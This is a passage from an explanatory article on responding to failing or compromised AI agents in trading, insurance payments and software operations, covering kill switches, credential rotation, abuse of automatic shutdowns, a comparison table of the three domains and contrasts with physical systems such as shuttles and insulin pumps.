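In the first few minutes, the insurer can rarely be 99 percent sure that no attacker is involved, so it should normally first cut off the agent's ability to act, then correct it. The banks in the Reuters report are preparing kill switches for "malfunctioning or compromised" agents. Cutting off the ability to act before attempting a correction would also have helped Knight, where there was no attacker.

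A possible attack also changes the repair. The insurer has to replace every password and key the agent could read, including those it had no reason to use. A full system backup may contain a program the intruder left behind, so the insurer should restore only the data from it, after checking for tampering, and rebuild the software from a trusted source.

Attackers can exploit automatic shutdowns. If ten strange invoices are enough to stop a payment agent, a fraudster can stop every payment by sending ten. Someone may also want an insurer to shut off its fraud-check agent so that false claims get through. The automatic response should therefore be narrow where possible, such as blocking one sender or credential. Payments must wait whenever the fraud check is out of service.

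### The three domains compared

| | How long until harm? | What is the safe state? | Who can intervene in time? | What do rules require? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trading** | Seconds to build up a dangerous position, minutes to threaten the firm | Open orders cancelled and no new risk, followed by a controlled reduction of positions | Automatic limits at the broker, then traders who reduce the positions | In the US, limits that the broker controls and a yearly certification by its chief executive |
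| **Payments and claims** | Seconds for an instant transfer, hours or longer for one that waits | Payments on hold, for a limited time | The insurer while it holds the payment, then only with the help of banks and recipients | In the euro area, a name check before transfers; in the EU, an answer to injured motor claimants within three months |
| **Software operations** | Seconds for a deletion, days if it takes effect later | No write access for the agent, and a copy of the data out of its reach | The permission system, or staff if deletion is delayed | In the EU, the ability to restore personal data, and reports of many breaches within 72 hours |

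Several choices that are right in these domains would be dangerous in a physical system. Cutting off a payment agent at the first suspicion of an intrusion is good practice, but cutting off a shuttle's controller on a level crossing would leave the shuttle in the path of a train. The shuttle should instead stop accepting outside commands and let a local fallback drive it off the tracks. Delaying a deletion gives people time to change their minds, but a shuttle has to brake immediately. A fixed daily limit on actions would also be wrong for a shuttle, because it must stop for the next pedestrian even after a hundred emergency stops.

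Repairing damage afterwards works for a wrong balance, and an insurer can reasonably accept some wrong payments because it expects to recover most of them. A shuttle operator can't accept injuries to pedestrians on the basis that it will compensate them later. Restoring a backup can also do harm. An insulin pump restored to its state of an hour ago loses the record of the dose it has delivered since then, and may deliver that dose again.
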